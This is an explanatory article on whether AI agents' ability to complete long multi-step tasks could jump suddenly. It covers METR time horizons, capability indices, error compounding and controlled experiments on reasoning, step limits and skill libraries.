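# Which AI capabilities could improve suddenly in the near term, and is autonomous multi-step work the leading candidate?

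## What counts as a step jump, and how is one measured?

A step jump in artificial intelligence (AI) is a gain between successive leading models that is well above what the earlier trend predicted. Developers release a new leading model every few months, and it usually improves on the last one by an amount that forecasters could have guessed, but occasionally the gain is much larger. People who follow the field disagree about which abilities are most likely to jump in the near term. A common candidate is agentic workflow execution, in which AI systems carry out long chains of actions with little human help, for example to fix a fault in a large program or prepare a report from forty documents.

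A jump matters to governments because it shortens the time to prepare. Suppose a ministry expects AI systems to be capable of large-scale benefit fraud in eighteen months, and needs twelve months to rebuild its identity checks. If a model with that capability arrives nine months earlier than expected, the ministry is three months short. Forecasts can become outdated quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, describes making predictions about software engineering in 2026 that felt "much too conservative" a month later.

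### Agents, workflows and harnesses

An agent is an AI model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until the model stops. A chatbot can read one invoice and answer a question about it, while an agent can work on a longer bookkeeping job, such as reconciling a month of invoices. It might open an invoice, look up the purchase order, search the bank statement for the payment, find that the supplier billed for twelve chairs but delivered ten, draft a query and move on to the next invoice. A whole job like this, made up of many steps that depend on one another, is called a workflow.

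The harness, which METR calls a scaffold, is the software around the model. It gives the agent access to the accounts and the email system, records which invoices have been checked, holds the standing instructions and ends the run at some limit, perhaps 500 actions or twenty dollars. The harness itself affects results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the organisation's old testing software than under its replacement.

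Counting steps is a poor way to judge how demanding a workflow is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything in the outside world. Failures also increase the count, since repeated retries can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty. The paper therefore calls a task long when success depends on remembering the state of things, respecting dependencies and recovering from errors. By that standard, processing 300 unrelated invoices is one short task done 300 times, but it becomes a workflow if a credit note on one invoice changes what the firm owes on another.

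### Three events that share a name

People use "jump" to mean a step jump, a lasting change of pace, or the crossing of a threshold. An invented series helps to separate these meanings. A capability score has risen by one point a month, with a new leading model every three months. At month 12, a model scores 118 instead of the 112 expected from the trend. The table shows the best score to date under different ways the series could continue.

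| Month | Old trend | Step jump, pace unchanged | Step jump that fades | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 103 | 103 | 103 | 103 |
| 6 | 106 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 9 | 109 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| 12 | 112 | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| 15 | 115 | 121 | 118 | 127 |
| 18 | 118 | 124 | 118 | 136 |
| 21 | 121 | 127 | 121 | 145 |

On a chart, a step jump that leaves the pace unchanged appears as a sudden rise between two parallel slopes. If the jump fades, the line goes flat until the old trend catches up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that this could happen if one model had unusually large computing power behind it and its successors did not. A change of pace appears as a bend, where the line turns upward at month 9 and stays steep. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a probable bend in April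 2024, after which leading models improved about twice as fast.

At month 12 the last three columns are identical, so no statistical method can tell them apart yet. The slope an analyst measures depends on where the new line starts. A line fitted from month 9 onward rises three points a month; from month 6 it rises two, and from month 3 it rises 1.6. The same thing happens with real data. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, the late slope was anywhere from 1.86 to 4.28 times the early one, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's figures.

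Later models show whether the pace of progress has changed, but slowly. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling of pace, their detector usually needed two to three months of new releases to detect it. In simulations with no change, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. As a precaution, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several rival shapes to the same data, including a straight line, a line with a single bend, a shift in level combined with a new slope, and various curves.

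Even then, whether there was a step jump can depend on which models are counted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) prompted such a dispute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay on AI that speeds up its own development, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone could fit a step jump with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models, which Anthropic uses but has not released, rule out that explanation.

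A score can cross a threshold without a step jump or a change in the trend's slope. Suppose a firm will let an agent reconcile invoices unsupervised only once it scores 110. On the old trend that happens between months 9 and 12, and the firm goes from using agents for none of its invoices to using them for all of them, while the score keeps rising by its usual one point a month. For the firm's bookkeepers, this change is as sudden as any in the table. A government can foresee it from the trend if somebody has worked out where the threshold lies, but it can't foresee a step jump that way.

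### Measuring by human time

The time horizon expresses an agent's ability as a length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

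METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average in which one very slow person counts for less. It then runs the agent several times on each task and marks each run a success or a failure. Finally it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% success on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

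p(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, while h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, an h of two hours and a β of 0.86, the agent succeeds on half of its attempts at two-hour tasks and 80% of its attempts at tasks of about 24 minutes. This fivefold gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They then plotted the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that h has a constant doubling time, which was about seven months in their data from 2019 to early 2025.

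METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and that agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. The human times come from experts who had never seen the project before, so they reflect how long a capable newcomer would take. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks near its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

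*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error matters less for spotting jumps, because if it moves every model alike, the gaps between them stay the same. Readings are least reliable at the top of the range, where a model that jumps would land. METR had actual human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged 2026 set, and it warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities it tracks are getting harder to measure.

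### Measuring by many tests at once

A capabilities index combines a model's results on many tests, called benchmarks, into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. An index is useful because single benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models nearly complete them and their scores no longer distinguish one model from another. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts a benchmark's useful life before saturation at one to three years.

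The method is close to item response theory, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes as a family of models linking a trait that nobody can observe directly to the answers people give. Imagine that one pupil sits an easy exam and another sits a hard one. Their marks are not comparable. But if enough other pupils sit both, their results reveal how much harder the second exam is, and everyone can go on the same scale. Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using the formula

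expected score = σ( α × (C − D) )

in which C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α reflects how tightly its questions cluster in difficulty. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. A model whose C equals a benchmark's D should score 50% on it. GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of about 142, scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

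Epoch AI sets the scale of its index arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes, so a score of 150 does not mean "15% better" than 130. A single score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on an image-based one, than their overall scores implied. A jump confined to agentic work would therefore show up strongly in an index with many agentic tasks and only faintly in one heavy with mathematics. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* offers as a best guess that it contains more agentic and coding tasks than Epoch AI's.

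### Months ahead of trend

Index points and hours of human work do not compare directly, so it helps to turn both into time. A model's months ahead of trend is its distance above the trend line divided by the line's monthly rise. In the invented series the model at month 12 scored 118 against a predicted 112, on a trend of one point a month:

(118 − 112) / 1 = 6 months ahead

For time horizons, distance from the trend is measured in doublings. If the trend predicts eight hours and a model reaches sixteen, the model is one doubling ahead, or four months if the horizon normally doubles every four months.

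The size of a jump, when expressed as time, depends on the assumed rate of progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) converts gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's index into three weeks of progress, at a pace of 29 points a year. At half that pace, the same gaps would equal six weeks. It is safest to fit the trend on earlier models only, because including the new model pulls the trend line towards it and shrinks the measured jump.

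Uncertainty can be converted to months in the same way. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval extends from nearly four months below the central estimate to nearly five months above it. Part of the error is common to all models and cancels out when they are compared, but a jump of two or three months would still be hard to establish from a single measurement.

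### Why the scale changes the impression

A gain can look sudden on one axis and ordinary on another. If the agent with the two-hour horizon improves to four hours and β stays the same, the gain looks dramatic in hours, but the agent's success rate rises only from 50% to about 64% on two-hour tasks and from 91% to 95% on eight-minute tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling at regular intervals, a chart in hours curves upward more and more steeply, while the same data form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

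Percentage scores can also make steady progress look like a jump. If capability rises by one unit with each release, scores on a benchmark with α equal to 1 might be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, rising fastest in the middle. If the questions are all about equally hard, so that α is 3, the scores go from 5% to 50% to 95% in two releases. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a test is very sensitive, but only within a narrow range of ability.

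*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further and argues that no existing scale guarantees that equal distances mean equal improvements. If hours were the true measure of ability, it notes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. This is a strong objection to claims such as "twice as capable", but it matters less for months ahead of trend, which measures how much earlier a model reached its score than the old trend would have. Stretching the vertical axis doesn't change the trend's date for that score if the trend line is stretched too. But a record-breaking model scores above all earlier ones, so analysts have to extend the line past their data. A line that is straight on one scale curves on another, so the date then depends on the scale they use.

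*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that task difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model passing through the 2-to-30-minute range could appear to jump after quite modest improvement.

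## Why might multi-step work improve suddenly when single steps improve slowly?

A modest improvement in a model can greatly improve its performance on long jobs, whatever scale an analyst uses, because every step is another chance to fail. For example, an agent that gets 98% of its steps right would make two mistakes on average when closing a firm's monthly accounts in 100 steps. Because each step builds on earlier ones, a single wrong balance can make the final accounts wrong. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills that single steps require.

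### How errors compound

Let p be the agent's step accuracy, the probability that it gets a single step right. Suppose that p is the same at every step, that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, and that nobody repairs an error. The agent then completes two steps with probability p × p, and n steps with probability

success = p^n

To find the length of job that the agent completes with a chosen probability s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), or

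n = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula from the same assumptions. The table applies this formula to four agents.

| Step accuracy | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Job length at 50% success | Job length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | about 0% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
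| 99% | 90% | 37% | about 0% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 1% | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

In a test of single steps, an agent with 99.9% accuracy would look barely better than one with 98%. But it makes one twentieth as many errors, so it can handle jobs twenty times as long. When accuracy per step is close to 100%, the number of steps in a job that an agent has a 50% chance of completing is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

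Earlier improvements hardly show in tests of the whole job. Raising step accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the error rate, but it lifts success on the 100-step job only from almost nothing to 0.6%. Going from 99% to 99.5% also halves the error rate, but it adds 24 percentage points.

Sinha and colleagues also used the formula in reverse to calculate the step accuracy an agent needs for its job length to keep doubling. An agent that completes one step half the time needs 71% accuracy to complete two steps at the same success rate. It needs about 84% for 4 steps, 92% for 8, 96% for 16, 98% for 32, 99% for 64 and 99.5% for 128. The required gain shrinks from 21 percentage points for the first doubling to about half a point for the last. Progress on single steps therefore seems to be running out even while the length of job an agent can complete grows exponentially.

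All this assumes that p is constant, but in Sinha and colleagues' own experiments, step accuracy fell as the job went on.

### What repair changes

The formula also leaves out repair. Agents can reread their work, run tests and undo mistakes. If a checker catches and correctly fixes a fraction c of the errors, the error rate that remains is

(1 − p) × (1 − c)

If an agent gets 98% of steps right and a checker fixes three quarters of its errors, the remaining error rate is 2% × 1/4, or 0.5% per step. This raises the agent's effective step accuracy to 99.5% and its success rate on a 100-step job from 13% to 61%, though the underlying model hasn't changed. A checker that fixed nine errors in ten would raise the success rate to 82%.

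Checkers also make mistakes. If the checker that fixes three quarters of the errors also spoils 1% of the correct steps, the error rate after checking is about 1.5% and success falls back to 23%.

Success also depends on when the work is checked. Suppose the agent with 98% accuracy is checked only at the end of the job and starts over once if the result is wrong. The second attempt raises its success rate from 13% to 25% but nearly doubles the work. If someone instead checks the work after every ten steps and allows one retry of any faulty stretch, the success rate reaches 71% with about 18% more work than a single attempt.

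These figures are correct only if the second attempt is independent of the first and the agent can undo the faulty stretch. An agent that misread a tax rule the first time will probably misread it again, and it can't undo a payment that has already left the bank.

### The half-life model

Steps are hard to count in real work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by measuring a task in human time, as METR does. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time:

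success = 2^(−t / h)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The result is the same whether an hour's work is treated as one step or as six ten-minute steps.

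The model has one number to estimate per agent, while METR's logistic curve has two. Ord fitted the model to METR's results for six agents and judged that it did about as well as the curve overall. The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322), its 90% horizon about a seventh, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

When Ord wrote, METR estimated that the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord thought this ratio of about a quarter was close enough to the half-life model's prediction, given the noise in the data. Later agents fit the model less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* tabulates METR's figures for six leading models released between November 2025 and April 2026, and their 80% horizons are roughly four to ten times shorter than their 50% horizons. For Claude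 Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's estimate is 70 minutes.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

In a footnote, Ord had already suggested one explanation, that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of all tasks, which are easy for it, and one hour on the other half, which are hard. On three-hour tasks, it succeeds at 88% of the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones, for an average of 50%. Its average reaches 80% only when tasks are down to about 40 minutes. The 50% horizon is therefore four and a half times as long as the 80% horizon, even though every task follows the half-life model exactly.

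There is good evidence for this kind of variety. GPT-5's mostly all-or-nothing record on tasks near its horizon looks much like the example. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding from Nguyen and Fithian's re-estimate of the time horizons, which covers more of METR's data. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent.

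It is harder to say how much the difficulty varies. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a model that allows for variation in difficulty and estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at under a minute, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied in the comments that his own similar model had produced 80% horizons for recent agents about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's model was treating errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

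Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the curve fitting. METR (2026) explains in a March note on its statistical choices that agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and that these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. When METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. METR derives both horizons from a single curve, so the 80% figure is not a fully independent measurement, as METR (2026) had warned in January.

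A rival explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) tested this with the Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use for failure rates that change over time:

success = exp(−(t / λ)^κ)

In this formula λ sets the scale. When κ equals 1, the curve is the half-life model, which has a constant failure rate. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls during the task. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. A κ of 0.6 makes the 50% horizon 6.6 times as long as the 80% horizon, a ratio well inside the measured range. Because of these results, Ord gave up the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

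He may have conceded too much. Zhao proves that whenever METR's logistic curve puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly that curve. Falling or rising failure rates can produce it too. The example above shows how a mixture can do this. By eight hours the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so making the tasks even longer mainly affects its results on the easy ones, and its average success rate falls slowly. Someone who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

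Repeated runs give more information because they help separate chance failures from differences in difficulty between tasks. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving every three-hour task, two runs would both succeed on a quarter of the tasks, whereas if it always solved half of them and never solved the rest, both runs would succeed on half. Zhao used this method on METR's data and found no evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For several leading models, the results suggested that it rises. This interpretation assumes that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task, but Zhao's own experiments showed that they sometimes are. The evidence that tasks vary in difficulty is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular pattern of failure within a task.

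### How sudden is the crossing?

Compounding makes success on a long job rise quickly, though still over months. On the half-life model, an agent that succeeds at an eight-hour task 20% of the time has a horizon of about 3.4 hours. To succeed 80% of the time, it needs a horizon of about 25 hours, roughly seven times longer, or 2.85 doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, this takes about ten months. That pace is towards the fast end of the range that Metavert reports from METR for the period since 2023. At METR's central estimate of 129 days per doubling, the same rise takes a year.

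If models improved at the faster pace and a new leading model came out every three months, successive models would succeed on this task about 6%, 20%, 41%, 60%, 75% and 85% of the time. A manager who tried the first model and didn't try another for nine months would see the success rate rise from about 6% to 60%. The change would seem sudden to her, even though no model had improved faster than the trend.

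Average success rises more slowly across a whole class of work because the tasks vary in difficulty. On METR's logistic curve, the 50% horizon is some multiple of the 80% horizon, and the 20% horizon is the same multiple of the 50% horizon. Raising average success on eight-hour tasks from 20% to 80% takes a 16-fold increase in the horizon if that multiple is four, and a 100-fold increase if it is ten. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that takes between 14 and 24 months.

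A firm that cares about one workflow may see its success rate rise much more steeply than the average across hundreds of tasks. Zhao's median estimates for leading models imply that the horizon needs to grow only two- to threefold for success on a single task to go from 20% to 80%, which takes four or five months at the same pace. This assumes that improving a model has the same effect on its success rate as shortening every task by the same proportion.

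The wait for 99% success is longer and much less certain. On the half-life model, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon does, again assuming a doubling every 3.6 months. But Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, a difference that equals more than 15 months of progress, and that the two curves fit the existing data about equally well. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because an accurate estimate would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it.

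### What a true jump would need

At this pace, a developer that releases a new model every three months cuts the error rate by a factor of about 1.8 with each release. To raise the success rate on a job from 20% to 80% in a single release, it would have to cut the error rate by a factor of seven. Compounding explains why a drop in the error rate would raise the success rate so much, but something else would have to cause the drop.

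Better error repair could suddenly improve multi-step work. If a model, or the harness around it, went from fixing half of its errors to fixing 90% of them, the remaining errors would drop fivefold, equivalent to more than eight months of progress on the trend. Gains in accuracy and repair also multiply, so a model that makes half as many errors, with a checker that misses half as large a share of them, can complete jobs four times as long. Developers can change a harness overnight, so this kind of gain could come without a new model.

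A single missing skill could also be responsible. In real work the steps are not equally hard, so the chance of finishing is the product of many different accuracies:

success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose closing the accounts takes 100 steps. An agent gets 99 of them right 99.9% of the time each, but reads a scanned bank statement correctly only 5% of the time, so it finishes the job less than 5% of the time. A new model that reads scans correctly 95% of the time, but is otherwise no better, would finish the job 86% of the time. The tasks that GPT-5 never solved, even though it always solved others of the same length, may contain steps like this.

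Such a gain would be a real jump for that firm, but the average score on a broad test might barely change. Jobs involve different obstacles, such as scanned documents, a login page or an unusual file format, and models overcome them at different times. Averaged over hundreds of tasks, these separate jumps form a smooth curve. The average would jump only if one improvement helped with most of the tasks at once, as a general gain in noticing and fixing mistakes might.

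### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden gains before agents were in wide use. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted such an ability. One of their examples was arithmetic, including adding three-digit numbers. OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, but scores rose steeply at about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

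Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates many of these jumps. An answer to a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so a smooth rise in the accuracy of each digit becomes a sharp rise in the score. The compounding formula applies here too, with digits in place of steps. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose gradually instead of suddenly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also made image-recognition models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

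Wei and colleagues had already accepted that exact-match scoring could make gradual improvement look like emergence. They thought this explanation was incomplete because abrupt gains also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where a model doesn't have to produce a long answer without errors.

A more practical reply, for workflows, is that users often face all-or-nothing outcomes themselves. A customs officer who finds one wrong code can hold up the whole shipment, even if the other 49 are correct. An all-or-nothing score is then the right one for the exporter, and the jump in it reflects a real change in how useful the agent is. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument still matters to a forecaster, because it implies that someone who had tracked the error rate could have seen the change coming.

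Not all work is all-or-nothing. An agent that correctly drafts 40 of 50 replies to customers has saved most of the effort, provided a person can easily spot the ten bad ones. Work is closest to all-or-nothing when errors are hard to find or when later steps depend on earlier ones.

Work since 2025 has shown that lenient scoring can mislead too. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step of a simple task, so they would have scored almost equally on a test of single steps. Yet the larger ones could continue for many more steps before making a mistake. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can create an illusion of slowing progress, nearly the reverse of the illusion that Schaeffer and colleagues described.

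Zhao's results also limit what anyone can forecast from final scores, because different patterns of error within a task can produce the same final result. Zhao therefore recommends that benchmarks also record whether a run is still correct at checkpoints fixed in advance. Checkpoints would also give earlier warning of improvement. An agent with 95% step accuracy finishes a 100-step job only 0.6% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from never, but it is still on course after ten steps 60% of the time. If its step accuracy rose to 97%, it would be on course after ten steps 74% of the time, while it would still finish the whole job less than 5% of the time.

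## Which changes to agents have produced large gains in controlled tests?

Researchers sometimes change one thing about an agent and rerun the same tasks, which gives an idea of what could cut the error rate sevenfold in a single release. Letting models reason step by step before they answer had the largest effect. Extra steps, written procedures and longer training examples have also produced large gains, but each helped only some models or some tasks.

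### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues tested how long a model can carry out a plan it is given. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. Because the researchers supplied both the plan (the words) and all the knowledge needed (the dictionary), any mistake was one of execution.

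In the first test, seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer directly, without reasoning first. The best, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of getting every total right fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. For it to fall within 15 turns, accuracy must have averaged less than about 95.5% per turn.

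The decline had two likely causes, the growing length of the conversation and the buildup of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no wrong totals in the history, the smaller models did worse than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further with every increase in the share of wrong totals.

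Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but like smaller models, they got worse as the number of errors in the history grew. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn largely by predicting the most likely continuation of a text. After a column of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

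Something similar may happen in more realistic work. The same researchers searched published records of failed agent runs for cases where an agent kept repeating or building on its own mistakes. They estimate this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. These figures are rough because deciding which steps were wrong is a matter of judgement.

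### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate work before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned this mode on in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier total in the history was wrong. The written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, which may be why the errors stopped spreading. The training may also have mattered, because developers reward these models for correct results as well as plausible continuations.

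A second test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the final total right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't do four, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, did more than 100. Among the leading reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be making about one mistake in 9,800 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900.

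All of these are 2025 models, and the ranking is long out of date. The comparison between DeepSeek's two models matters more, because a gain of at least 25-fold is far more than any trend in the previous sections would produce in one release. But the task was very simple. An agent with a programming tool could add thousands of numbers with one line of code, and Sinha and colleagues describe success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for real work.

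They also tried asking models to recheck the total at every turn. This helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks produced so much text that the models soon reached their length limit. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports a similar pattern: self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning unless the model gets outside evidence, such as a test result. The checker in the earlier accounting example, which fixed three quarters of the errors, would probably need such evidence.

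Keeping only the most recent turns worked much better. But a running total is an unusual task because the latest total contains everything the model needs. An agent that pays invoices might pay one twice if it forgot last week's payments.

### More steps

A low step limit can hide a model's abilities. Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Odysseys* on 200 web tasks, most of them based on people's real browsing histories. One task is to find ten New York surgeons who repair knee ligaments, list them in a spreadsheet and leave each surgeon's profile open in a tab. An AI grader checked every run against about six requirements, and a run counted as perfect only if it met them all. On a sample of 120 runs, the AI grader agreed with human graders 93% of the time.

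With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks perfectly, more than any of the other seven models. With no change to the model, its score rose to 59.5% at 150 steps and 76.5% at 200. The 100-step limit had stopped it on 39% of tasks, often while it was still making progress. In the longer runs, it met about as many requirements per step as before.

This improvement was expensive. A hundred steps took Opus about half an hour and cost $2.50, so a full 200-step run would cost $5. Even if every run still unfinished at 200 steps had eventually succeeded, the score would have reached only 86%. In other runs, the agent gathered information but never wrote the document it had to deliver, or abandoned good progress for a shortcut that failed.

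Extra steps did not help a weaker model. Jang and colleagues gave 76 of the hardest tasks to Opus and Qwen 3.5-9B, a much smaller model. Raising the limit from 100 to 200 steps increased Opus's score from about 10% to 65%. Qwen solved one task in the first 100 steps and none in the next 100, and only about a tenth of its runs used the whole allowance. It tended to switch between tabs without finishing any part of the task.

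A step limit is also a poor basis for comparing developers. GPT-5.4 averaged two actions per step, while Opus always sent one, so the same 100-step limit allowed GPT-5.4 about twice as many actions.

### Memory and written procedures

On long jobs, agents forget what they have done and meet operations they don't know how to perform. A library of skills can help with the unfamiliar operations. Each skill is a short set of written instructions for a recurring operation, which the harness adds to the model's input when they seem useful. Choosing the right skill depends on knowing what the agent has already done, because instructions for finding a passport number are only a distraction once the agent has it.

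Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking*, built a system that records what an agent has done and what has failed, and uses this record to choose up to three skills before each action. They left the main model, Qwen3.8-27B, unchanged and trained only the parts that keep the record and choose the skills. On ALFWorld, success on single-stage chores, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere, rose 9.7 points to 97%. On multi-stage chores, such as cleaning something before putting it away, success rose 30.1 points, from 60% to 90%.

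Much of the second gain came from supplying one missing piece of knowledge. The agent had succeeded at only 6% of the chores that involved heating. When it had to put a hot apple in the fridge, it placed the apple in the microwave, closed the door and pressed start, as a person would. But the game accepts a heating command only while the agent is holding the object. When the microwave didn't work, the agent tried the stove, the toaster and the coffee machine until it ran out of steps. With the written skill, which stated the rule, success on heating chores rose to 83%. Without these chores, the gain on multi-stage work would be about 20 points.

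Gains on other tests were smaller. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps, the system raised success by 6.5 points on the easiest tasks, 10.5 on the middle group and 2.7 on the hardest. A simpler method, which picked skills based on the current situation and ignored the agent's earlier actions, lowered success on the hardest tasks from 62% to 56%. On SkillsBench, a demanding collection of computer tasks, the full system raised success from 6% to 16%. With a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, in place of Qwen, skills raised success on ALFWorld only from about 7% to 8%.

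Memory can also keep an agent working for days. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Salesforce that spent ten days reproducing a published machine learning result, while a person checked on it once a day. Its working memory was cleared 47 times, and each time it resumed from files that recorded its plan, decisions and the state of its experiments.

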